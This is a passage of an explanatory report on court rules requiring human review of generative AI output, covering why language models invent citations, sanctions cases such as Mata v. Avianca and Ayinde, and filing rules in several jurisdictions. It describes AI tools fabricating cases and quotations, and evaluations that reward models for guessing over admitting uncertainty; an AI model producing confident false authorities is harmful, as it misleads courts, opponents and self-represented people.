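# Human review requirements for AI in courts and legal practice, and whether they can be enforced

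## What is a human-in-the-loop requirement, and why do courts want one?

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must review the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system and remain responsible for any use of it. Courts aim such rules mainly at generative AI, such as ChatGPT, which produces new text or other content from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Lawyers use generative AI to research the law and draft filings. Self-represented parties use it for work a lawyer would otherwise do, and some judges' staff have used it to help prepare rulings. Its output sometimes cites court decisions that do not exist.

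The Supreme Court of India (2026) defines human-in-the-loop in its draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, published on 3 June. Regulation 3(zb) describes a process of "mandatory human review, supervision and verification" of whatever an AI system generates, in which a human always makes the final decision and is responsible for it. The regulations were still a draft in late November, when the Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported on them.

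### How a model comes to invent a case

ChatGPT and its competitors run on language models. Developers first train these models on a very large body of text to estimate how likely any string of words is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this training leads to false statements even if every sentence in the training text is true.

Their proof turns a problem of writing into a problem of sorting. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, some valid and some false. Anyone can use a language model to sort the pile, by counting as valid each statement to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues showed that a model which sorts badly must also write badly:

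error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. Both corrections are small where the facts are arbitrary. For a person's birthday, |V|/|E| is 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong, and δ tends to be small after the first stage of training.

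A model can easily learn to tell correct spelling and grammar from errors because they follow patterns. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so learning a million of them doesn't help with the next. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model should be expected to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Kalai, one of the researchers, and requested an answer only if it was known, the model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

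*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, contrasts one-off details, which yield unavoidable errors, with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. A legal citation contains both. Its form is a regularity: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. Which case appears at page 1339 of volume 925 is a one-off detail. A model can therefore get the form exactly right and the content wrong, producing a false citation that looks genuine.

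Developers use further training to reduce these errors, but the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues observed that most tests of language models are scored like a multiple-choice exam, where a student who guesses will on average beat one who leaves blanks. A model that always answers therefore outranks an otherwise similar model that sometimes outputs "I don't know".

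Output that looks plausible but is false or unsupported is commonly called hallucination. The Indian draft applies the word to misstated precedents and statutes as well as invented ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found in real American court filings into five kinds: the case does not exist, the name and the reference belong to different cases, the page number is wrong, the quotation does not appear in the decision, or a real and accurately quoted decision does not support the point.

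How often this happens depends on the model. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations, counting only the first two kinds of error. The error rate fell from around 25 percent with GPT-3.5 to 1.23 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that the best models almost never invented a section of a statute, even without a search tool. When given a search tool, all 13 proprietary models invented sections at a rate at or near zero, while some models that seldom or never used it invented up to 23.8 percent of the sections they cited.

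Those Thai results concern statutes, which are far fewer than court decisions, and do not establish what happens in practice. People in court use whatever version is available to them, and all eight ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested had once been the free default. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some of them marketed as free of hallucinations, also hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries.

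### Mata v. Avianca

The problem became widely known through a personal injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart struck his knee on a flight, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, practised in state courts and had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research database, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. According to Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Schwartz typed requests such as "show me more cases", and ChatGPT generated descriptions of cases that did not exist. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing that cited them because Schwartz could not practise in that federal court.

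Avianca's lawyers reported in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases. The two men stood by the cases, and when Castel ordered copies, they handed in excerpts that ChatGPT had written. One of these, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, begins as a wrongful death claim and changes without explanation into a claim by a passenger who lost a seat on an overbooked flight. Its citation belonged to another case, and several of the decisions it cited were also invented.

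In June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a joint $5,000 sanction (a court's penalty for misconduct in a case) on them and their firm. They also had to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and said the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca or the court first questioned the cases. He had called the situation unprecedented. A public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* now lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations.

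### What a false citation costs a court

In a system of precedent, judges decide disputes partly by following earlier decisions in similar cases. Those decisions are therefore part of the law, and anyone who cites an invented one is citing what Liu and colleagues call "made-up law".

When a filing cites a fake case, the opposing lawyers are usually the first to spend time looking for it. They can open a real case in a moment, but a case they can't find might be unpublished, misnumbered or in another database, so it is hard to know when to stop searching. Opponents have started to seek repayment for this work. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their false citations.

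Judges lose time too, first looking for the non-existent cases and then deciding what to do about the person who cited them. Lee Dunst, a magistrate judge in New York who found five such cases in one motion, complained of having to survey the law on lawyers' misuse of AI "rather than resolving a routine matter of civil procedure". In *Mata*, the clerk of a federal appeals court had to confirm that the court had not issued the *Varghese* decision.

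The worst outcome is a ruling that rests on a false citation, because other people then rely on the ruling. In late 2024, a tax tribunal in Bengaluru, India, withdrew an order within a week of issuing it, after discovering that it cited several non-existent higher-court decisions. The tribunal appeared to have copied them from the government lawyer's submission, according to *Citing the Unseen* (2026), a comparative study of such incidents.

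In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after a defence lawyer pointed out that it misstated the outcomes of three cases and attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the plaintiffs in another securities case had already cited the opinion to their own court as authority. They agreed to withdraw the citation. Neals later acknowledged that a staff member had used generative AI.

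False citations can also spread by accident. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions stage listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, then caught the mistake and corrected it. Castel also worried that a future litigant might defy a genuine ruling by claiming to doubt its authenticity.

### Signing, checking and being able to catch the error

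A court that asks for a human in the loop may want someone to sign the work, someone to check it, or someone able to catch its errors, and any of these can be present without the others.

LoDuca signed the filing and declared under penalty of perjury that it was true, but he had not read any of the cases cited in it. He testified that he was "basically looking for a flow" and for large grammatical errors, and that he trusted a colleague of more than twenty-five years. A signature gives the court somebody to penalise, and the fear of a penalty may make people more careful, but signing a filing does not itself remove false citations.

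Verifying a citation means opening the source and confirming that it exists, contains the quoted words and supports the writer's point. An institution can have a good procedure for this and still fail to follow it. In 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, withdrew an order containing false information. In a letter summarised in ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*, he explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that the court had posted an early draft without the standard review, in which several lawyers read a draft.

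The reviewer's ability to catch an error is harder to write into a rule. Schwartz looked for the *Varghese* decision and could not find it, but he still cited it or went on defending it. He testified that he assumed it was unpublished or difficult to access and never thought that ChatGPT could make a case up. Castel did not accept all of this and found that he had consciously avoided the truth. But limited database access and unfamiliar law are common, and self-represented parties are worse off than Schwartz. They lack commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent a case, as Liu and colleagues note. The kind of error also matters, because a search in a good database will reveal that a case does not exist, but somebody has to read and understand a real case to notice that it does not support an argument.

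The Indian definition clearly covers checking, and its language of responsibility and accountability serves the same purpose as a signature. It does not address whether the reviewer has the time, sources or skill to find a mistake, although the draft has a separate chapter on training. This is a real gap, because a reviewer who cannot tell a fake case from a real one would meet the definition without protecting anyone.

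### When a duty to check is enforceable

A duty to check is enforceable when four conditions hold. The duty must be clear enough that people can tell whether they have broken it. Someone must usually detect a breach. An identifiable person must answer for it. The consequence must be predictable, so that a lawyer deciding whether to open the last six cases knows roughly what could happen if they skip them.

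*Mata* came close to meeting all four. The duty came from Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, under which anyone who signs or files a paper certifies its legal arguments after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". That standard is loose, but a lawyer who reads none of the cases cited has made no inquiry. Detection depended on an opponent with a reason to check the citations, as it did with the opinion that Neals withdrew.

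LoDuca's name was on the filing, and Rule 11 normally makes the firm jointly responsible. American courts have since rejected the excuse that the software was to blame. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities in a brief "regardless of how they came to appear" there. The Supreme Court of India's draft would likewise bar officials from blaming AI hallucination to avoid accountability for a plainly wrong decision.

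The penalty was the least certain part. A judge applying Rule 11 can strike out the paper, reprimand the lawyer, order training, impose a fine or report the lawyer for discipline, and should choose the least severe measure that will deter a repetition. This discretion lets the judge fit the penalty to the person, but it also makes the penalty hard to predict, and predictability matters more for deterrence than severity does.

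Who can impose a consequence depends on who broke the duty. The court hearing the case acts first, and it has more direct power than any other body over a self-represented party, who holds no professional licence. An appeal court can undo a ruling that rests on false material. *Citing the Unseen* reports that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a lower court's order in 2025 on suspicion that its reasoning was AI-generated. The Karnataka High Court moved the Bengaluru tax dispute to a different bench. Appeal courts can also penalise the lawyers who file before them.

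A lawyers' regulator can act against a lawyer's right to practise, usually after a court reports the lawyer to it in a referral. Courts in South Africa and in Trinidad and Tobago have made such referrals, and one in Australia ended in a caution. These regulators don't supervise judges in their judicial work, which is the job of whatever body disciplines the judiciary, under its own code of conduct. Bruce Green, a legal ethics professor quoted in ABA Journal on the Neals opinion, pointed out that judges also have a duty to work competently and diligently and can face sanctions for the kinds of errors lawyers make. Neals and Wingate withdrew their own rulings after litigants complained, and gave their explanations in letters to a senator.

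## What do the ordinary duties of lawyers already require them to check?

Lawyers had a duty to check court filings long before generative AI. In the nineteenth century, the American judge Joseph Story wrote that a lawyer who signed a document vouched for its substance as well as its form. According to *Reasonable Inquiry* (1985), a law review article, the historical sources Story cited did not support his claim, but an English court accepted it in 1877. Today American federal courts apply a procedural rule about signatures, and lawyers in both countries must also follow professional codes of conduct.

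### What a signature certifies

In *Mata*, Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires at least one lawyer in the case to sign every filing, or the party to sign if it has no lawyer. A judge must strike an unsigned paper unless someone promptly signs it.

Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies four things about it:

1. It has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
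2. Its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law.
3. Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
4. Its denials of the other side's facts are reasonable.

Citing an invented case conflicts with the second of these, because the lawyer is presenting a decision that no court made as existing law.

The signer certifies this only "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after a reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who checks properly and still gets the law wrong has therefore not broken the rule. The committee that drafted the modern wording in 1983 listed some factors in what is reasonable: how much time the signer had, whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts, whether the paper took a plausible view of the law, and whether the signer depended on another lawyer. The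 committee also warned judges against using hindsight.

These allowances rarely excuse a false citation. A lawyer may have only the client's word for what happened on a flight, but can check what a court decided without relying on the client. A deadline tight enough to excuse a thin investigation of the facts usually still leaves time to look up a case.

The standard is objective, so the signer's sincerity is not enough. The committee described it as stricter than the older good-faith test, which it thought had not deterred abuse. Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT could not make up a case would not satisfy the standard, even if it was sincere. But a breach does not guarantee a penalty. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that courts have declined to impose sanctions where nobody established bad faith, as in *United States v. Cohen*.

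The duty also continues after filing. "Later advocating" a paper counts as presenting it, so a lawyer who insists on an argument after learning that it has no merit is in breach even if the original inquiry was reasonable. A lawyer who corrects a mistake quickly gets some protection. An opponent who wants a sanction must send the lawyer the motion and wait 21 days before filing it, and cannot file it if the lawyer withdraws or corrects the paper in that time. A judge who acts without a motion does not have to wait.

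Until 1993, the rule also stated that signing a paper certified that the signer had read it. The committee removed this provision as unnecessary because nobody could meet the other requirements without reading the paper.

### Competence, candour and supervision

Rule 11 covers papers in federal civil cases, while codes of professional conduct cover a lawyer's work more generally. A lawyer who breaks these codes can lose the right to practise. Most American states model their codes on the Model Rules of the American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation. In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which gives guidance on applying those rules to generative AI. The opinion binds nobody directly, because each state enforces its own code.

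*Verify, Guide, Train* (Robinson, Dickens and Gershenfeld, 2026) reports the committee's conclusion that lawyers must review AI output before submitting it to a court, including by checking the citations and correcting errors of fact and law. Three older duties support that conclusion.

The first duty is competence, which under Model Rule 1.1 means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. An official comment adds that lawyers should keep up with the "benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". A lawyer who uses a chatbot for research therefore needs to know that it can invent a case. The ABA committee called generative AI "a rapidly moving target", so lawyers need to keep learning about it. Restrepo and colleagues argue that such guidance from the ABA and several states has substantially weakened ignorance as an excuse.

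The duty of candour under Rule 3.3 is narrower, and prohibits a lawyer from *knowingly* making a false statement of fact or law to a court. Restrepo and colleagues therefore treat a first, unwitting false citation as a failure of competence and diligence. It becomes a failure of candour if the lawyer relies on the case after learning that it is false or receiving a strong warning.

In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a New York appeal over a mortgage foreclosure, the defendant's opening brief cited six non-existent cases, and the bank pointed this out. The total rose to at least 23 over five filings. Rovini (2026), in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era*, notes that more than half of the invented cases came after the bank's warning. The defendant's lawyer suggested that most of the citations were accurate, which the judges found incompatible with basic duties of candour.

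Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require partners and supervising lawyers to see that junior lawyers and other staff meet professional standards. Briefpoint, a legal software company, summarises Opinion 512 as requiring a firm's management to set a clear policy on AI and train its staff.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

English lawyers have similar duties. The leading decision on how these duties apply to AI is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which two judges also dealt with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Other judges had referred both cases under the Hamid jurisdiction, the court's power to enforce the duties lawyers owe it.

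Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey, a London council, for not housing him while it reviewed a decision about his homelessness. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted his claim and cited five cases that did not exist. One of them, *El Gendi v Camden*, had the citation number of a real case about a charity's business rates.

The council's solicitor could not find the cases and wrote twice to Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had instructed Forey. A month after the first letter, the centre sent a reply that Forey had drafted, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and declining to explain them. A judge ordered Forey and the centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs.

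Forey denied using AI for her research. She said she had taken the cases from her own list, which she had since deleted on a senior colleague's advice. In the High Court's view, she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it, and either would be contempt of court. The judges still decided not to start contempt proceedings, for reasons that included her inexperience and that, in proceedings against her alone, the court could not examine the people responsible for training and supervising her.

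In the second case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put it before the court without checking it. A court assistant listed 45 citations, of which 18 were to non-existent cases. Many of the real cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge who was considering the application. The High Court took this as a sign that Hussain had not known the decision was fake, since an attempt to deceive the judge that way was bound to fail.

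The judges held that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. The sources they named were the official databases of legislation and judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, as they would when relying on a trainee's work or an internet search. None of this was new law, since barristers already had a duty not to mislead a court knowingly or recklessly, and solicitors could already make only properly arguable submissions.

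A court can respond to a breach in several ways:

- criticise the lawyer publicly
- make a costs order, including a "wasted costs" order that makes lawyers pay for the expense they caused
- strike out the case
- refer the lawyer to a regulator
- start contempt proceedings
- refer the matter to the police

The judges expected most cases of false citation to warrant referral to a regulator, and public criticism alone to be enough only in exceptional cases. Contempt is harder to establish because carelessness is not enough. The lawyer must have known that the material was false or lacked an honest belief that it was true.

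The regulators for barristers and solicitors had both warned about invented material in late 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, had done so in January 2024. The judges concluded that guidance was not enough and called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators, managing partners of law firms and heads of chambers (the senior barristers who lead groups of self-employed colleagues). At future Hamid hearings, the court will ask whether these leaders met this responsibility. But the judges did not specify which measures would be sufficient, so a head of chambers who holds one training session a year can't know whether that is enough.

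### The Civil Justice Council's review

The Civil Justice Council, which keeps the civil courts of England and Wales under review, has since considered whether lawyers need new rules. It agreed to set up a working group in January 2025, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, and the group issued its final report in October 2026.

The group decided that lawyers' existing duties should remain the starting point. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that the group wants a new practice direction (an official supplement to the court rules) to "consolidate and clarify" the courts' approach to accuracy, verification and responsibility, and to explain the existing sanctions. The Civil Procedure Rule Committee would have to write the practice direction, so it is still a proposal.

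The group rejected general requirements for lawyers to declare that they had used AI in written arguments and to name their tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It also decided against making parties ask permission to use AI, Carolino (2026) notes in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

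It treated evidence differently. Witnesses of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statements, and experts would have to disclose such use in enough detail for others to test their evidence. The distinction makes sense, because anyone can check a citation against a law report, but no database contains what a witness would have written unaided. The wording may cause trouble, however. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports lawyers' concern that even routine preparation and research could count as "influencing" a statement.

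### The four steps of a complete check

These duties add a fourth step to verifying a citation, which is to confirm that the case is still good law. For every case a lawyer cites, the full check is:

1. **The case exists.** The lawyer finds it in an authoritative source and confirms that the name and number belong together. Somebody who searched only for the number given for *El Gendi* would have found a genuine judgment.
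2. **The quotation is exact.** The lawyer compares it with the judgment, word for word.
3. **The holding supports the point.** The holding is what the court actually decided, and the lawyer has to read enough of the judgment to know what that was.
4. **The case is still good law.** The lawyer checks that no higher or later court has overturned it and that no new statute has replaced the law it applied. Under Rule 11, an argument needs support in *existing* law, so an accurate account of an overruled case is not enough.

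Forey's claim provides an example of a real case that would have failed this check. She wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house someone during a review, but the section provides that the council "may" do so. She later told the High Court that she had meant to cite *Kelly v Birmingham*, a real 2009 decision, but admitted that it concerned section 188(1). That subsection does impose a duty, but it applies at an earlier stage, while the council is still looking into a person's application.

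Suppose she had cited *Kelly* for her statement about section 188(3) and accurately quoted what it said about the duty to provide housing, and no later court had overruled the case.

| Step | What the lawyer would find | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | The name and number lead to the 2009 judgment | Pass |
| Is the quotation exact? | The words match | Pass |
| Does the holding support the point? | The judgment concerns section 188(1), not section 188(3) | Fail |
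| Is it still good law? | No later court has overruled it | Pass |

Only the third step catches the error. A lawyer who only looked up the case, compared the quotation and confirmed that the case was still good law would have filed a false statement of the law with a correct citation. Reading section 188(3) would also have revealed the mistake, so lawyers need to check statutes as well as cases. This kind of error occurred in *Zzaman*, a 2025 tax appeal in which a man who represented himself used AI to write his arguments, and the tribunal found that the genuine cases he cited did not support them.

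Forey argued that the legal principles in her claim were sound even though the cases were fake, and her side compared this to a tin with the wrong label but the right contents. The High Court replied that the comparison "entirely misses the point". A judge can't use a case that nobody can read to check whether a principle is sound. Forey had also misstated the law, by turning a council's discretion into a duty. Others had already tried the same defence, including Bandla, a solicitor who cited 25 non-existent cases while appealing against being struck off. The judge rejected his defence and struck out his grounds of appeal.

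Checking a sample of citations is not enough either. Restrepo and colleagues argue that a language model can produce a long run of correct legal analysis and then invent a case, after the reader has come to trust it. They demonstrate this with a heavily simplified model and numbers they chose, so they have not shown how often it happens in practice. But in *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist, and a lawyer who checked only a few citations could have happened to pick only real cases. Rovini recommends opening the original source for every case, checking every quotation and recording a supervisor's approval.

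### Who answers when lawyers share the work

Several people often contribute to one filing. Under Rule 11, any lawyer who signs, files, submits or later argues it is responsible for it. This includes local counsel, a lawyer admitted to a particular court who files there for colleagues from elsewhere. Relying on another lawyer can affect whether an inquiry was reasonable, but each responsible lawyer must still make one.

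In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a large law firm put research from others into a brief without checking it. When the court raised concerns, the lawyers sent a revised brief that still contained about six AI errors and did not mention AI. Robinson and colleagues call the case a series of compounding failures because the lawyers missed a chance to fix the problem.

*Federal Civil Procedure Rule 11*, a law review article, recounts that in 1989 the US Supreme Court held only the individual signer liable under Rule 11. The current rule reverses that decision by making the firm jointly responsible, which gives partners a financial reason to supervise even if they never see the brief.

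Clients have more protection, because Rule 11 doesn't let judges fine represented clients for legal arguments that lack a basis in law. State rules can differ, and clients can still be liable for their own conduct. In *LeTennier*, the New York court fined both the defendant and his lawyer for pursuing a frivolous appeal. The defendant had kept filing his own papers, and there were signs that he had written some of the appeal papers himself.

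In *Ayinde*, the High Court referred Forey to her regulator because she had drafted and signed the claim. It also referred Victor Amadigwe, the solicitor in charge at the law centre, to his regulator because he had done too little after the council's clear warning. It asked the regulator to consider how he had satisfied himself that Forey was competent. His centre had not usually checked barristers' citations. The court found that Sunnelah Hussain, the paralegal who sent the "cosmetic errors" email, was not at fault because she had repeatedly asked Forey for the cases and had followed her supervisor's instructions.

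In *Al-Haroun*, the judges also referred the lawyer, Abid Hussain, to his regulator, even though his client accepted the blame for the false citations. They found it extraordinary that a lawyer had relied on a client for legal research. A barrister had seen the papers and advised against making the application, apparently without mentioning the false citations. The judges did not refer the barrister, because he had not put the material before the court and the evidence about his advice was unclear. The duty to check citations is therefore less clear for lawyers who only comment on a draft than for those who sign it.

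### People who represent themselves

Self-represented parties in American federal courts sign their own papers and make the same certification as a lawyer. The objective standard applies regardless of legal training. In *Business Guides* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that it also binds clients who sign papers alongside their lawyers. But the 1983 committee left judges room to consider the circumstances of people without lawyers, and named the lack of legal advice as a factor in choosing a sanction, so their sanctions are likely to be milder.

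People who represent themselves in court are not bound by lawyers' professional codes, so they have no duty of technological competence and a court can't refer them to a lawyers' regulator. In England, a judge can still order them to pay costs, strike out their case or begin contempt proceedings.

Contempt is difficult to use. In *Olsen*, decided in 2025, two people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent appeal decision. They said the summary had come from their "extensive legal network". The judge decided "somewhat reluctantly" against contempt proceedings. He doubted that any judge could be sure, to the criminal standard of proof, that the two knew the summary was fake.

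Many self-represented parties also don't know how to check. Mrs Harber, who appealed against a tax penalty in 2023, gave the tribunal nine invented decisions that she said a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied. When the tribunal members told her they could not find the decisions, she asked how they knew the tax authority's cases were real. She had not heard of the free websites that publish judgments.

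The tribunal in *Zzaman* suggested some precautions for people in this position, such as asking an AI tool to cite specific paragraphs and to give no answer if it is unsure. The High Court did not think the second instruction would make much difference, and regarded checking the output against an authoritative source as the critical safeguard. That is sound advice, but people who can read a judgment for free may still lack the training to work out what it decided.

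The Civil Justice Council's working group could not fill this gap, because its remit covered only legal representatives. It recommended that the Council and the rule committee consider guidance for self-represented parties "as a matter of urgency". Legal Futures reports that Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the group, has separately suggested a strict page limit for these parties to set out their cases, to help judges cope with claims drafted by AI. The limit would not help the parties check their claims.

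## Do special AI filing rules add anything to the older duties?

The Civil Justice Council's working group decided against a general duty for lawyers to declare their use of AI. Some courts elsewhere have written special rules for AI in filings, of three kinds. A disclosure rule requires the filer to tell the court about any use of AI. A certification rule requires the filer to sign a statement that the contents have been verified. A verification rule requires the filer to verify every citation, whether or not they used AI.

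Suppose a lawyer asks ChatGPT for ten cases and cites them all without reading them, and three do not exist. If she discloses that she used AI, she has complied with a disclosure rule. Under a certification rule, she has signed a false statement, and she breaches a general duty to verify as soon as she files. Now suppose all ten cases are real, and she reads them and cites them correctly. A disclosure rule still requires her to disclose that she used AI, although her filing is no riskier than one she researched in a library.

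### Disclosure in Canada and India

Canada's Federal Court, a national trial court that hears mostly immigration cases, introduced a disclosure rule in December 2023. It covers anyone who uses AI to create new content for a court filing. According to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024), the filer must declare in the first paragraph that AI generated some of the document's content.

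Justice Alan Diner, who chaired the court's technology committee, explained the rule in a video the following November. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) reports that he told filers to ask themselves whether AI was doing something they would previously have done themselves or given to a junior colleague. Asking AI for the leading cases counts, even if a lawyer then verifies every one, and so does having it translate a decision, but checking grammar doesn't.

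Diner said the declaration was meant to alert the court and the other side so that they could check the document, and he hoped opposing lawyers would do most of the checking. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI*, saw no convincing reason for a declaration where a person had properly verified the content. He is right that a declaration adds nothing to a filing that somebody has checked, but it could still be useful as a warning because an opponent can't tell which filings have been checked.

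The Supreme Court of India's draft would also require disclosure. Under regulation 43(3), a party or lawyer who uses an AI tool to prepare a document, pleading or piece of evidence must disclose this when submitting it, using a declaration or certificate in a set format. The court can then ask which system the filer used, how much it contributed and what the filer did to verify the output. Regulation 43 does not itself require the filer to confirm that anyone has checked the citations, so whether the filer must do so depends on the wording of the form.

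The parties' duty also has no minimum threshold. Regulation 43(1) requires courts to inform the parties when an AI tool "materially assists" the court's work, but 43(3) has no such qualification for parties. The draft's definition of AI excludes general-purpose software unless it has AI embedded in it. A lawyer who tidies up a paragraph with an AI feature in a word processor might therefore have to declare it.

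Regulation 3(1)(y) sets a stricter duty within its definition of generative AI, where few self-represented parties would think to look. It prohibits anyone from filing AI-generated content without disclosing its origin and having it verified through a central mechanism, which the authorities have not yet designed.

Under Regulation 43(6), a person who submits a filing that turns out to be false or misleading "by reason of its AI-generated character" bears full responsibility and cannot use the nature of AI output as a defence. The court can make whatever orders it thinks fit, but the regulation specifies no penalties. Under this wording, a judge may also have to decide whether AI caused the error. In *Ayinde*, the High Court never established whether Forey had used AI.

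### The Tenth Circuit's certificate

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, in Denver, posted a certification rule on 20 November 2026 for filings that use AI, effective from the start of 2027. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a person has verified all cited authorities and quotations.

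The version that the court put out for comment in September covered more than citations. As described in InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian news report that draws on Reuters, anyone who had prepared a document with AI would have to confirm that a person had independently checked:

- that every case and other source exists
- that the quotations are correct
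- that the references and the legal analysis are reliable
- that the document meets procedural and ethical requirements

Henderson lists what the court can do about a violation:

- treat the affected issue as waived, which means refusing to consider that argument
- strike the document
- affirm the lower court's decision or dismiss the appeal
- impose a fine
- make the filer pay some of the opponent's legal fees

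Some of these powers are not new. In December 2025 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit (2025) upheld a ruling against Rashonna Moore, who represented herself in an employment discrimination case. As an alternative ground, it dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI. The following February it fined a lawyer $1,000 in *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, which the Denver Gazette (2026) described as apparently the court's second case of false AI-generated material.

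The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings before submitting them, but the court kept seeing AI-generated material that nobody had properly checked. The rule therefore serves mainly as a warning. Moore could not have read in advance that she might lose her appeal for misusing AI, but someone who files in 2027 can.

Waiver lets the judges match the penalty to the mistake, because a party who supports one of four arguments with an invented case can lose only that argument. However, it can also penalise the wrong person. Rule 11 does not let judges fine represented clients for their lawyers' bad legal arguments, but a client in the Tenth Circuit could lose an issue, or the whole appeal, because a lawyer did not look up a cited case.

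### New York's optional certificate

New York's state courts require neither disclosure nor certification. The New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) brought Part 161 of the courts' rules into force on 1 June, covering civil and criminal cases. Its policy is that courts should not require people to disclose AI use when they submit papers, because filers have the same duties whatever tools they use. A judge can still ask about AI use later, as the law firm Fox Rothschild noted of the proposed version in *AI in New York Litigation Current Practice and Proposed Changes*.

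Part 161 also offers a model certification rule that individual courts may adopt. Under this rule, anyone who uses AI must "carefully review the paper and independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. By signing, they certify that they did this review and that the paper contains nothing fabricated.

The certificate addresses fabricated material, so it is narrower than the four-step check that lawyers' ordinary duties require. A filer who cites a real case that does not support the argument, or one that a higher court has overruled, has not cited a fabricated case but may still break the older rules, which the model rule restates. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* says Part 161 largely reflects existing ethical obligations.

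The model rule expects people who use an AI tool to understand its "capabilities and limitations", which may be almost impossible to enforce. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's rules and guidance on AI, argues that the evidence needed for this does not exist. Researchers have measured how often particular tools fail at particular times, but not how serious the failures are or how easily people can detect them. A judge could reasonably expect a lawyer to know that chatbots invent cases, but it would be harder to fault someone for not knowing how often a certain tool misstates holdings in housing law.

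### Florida's duty to get every citation right

Florida used to have both disclosure and certification rules, which varied by trial court. In February 2026 the Seventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Artificial Intelligence Administrative Order* (2026) required a certificate for filings prepared with generative AI in four counties, including the one around Daytona Beach. The signer had to state "I have independently verified the accuracy" of citations, quotations, paraphrases and any legal analysis drafted by AI. A judge could strike the filing, deny the request or impose a fine for an AI error or for a missing certificate alone.

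The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Disclosure of Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), an April order covering Palm Beach County, required lawyers and people without lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI.

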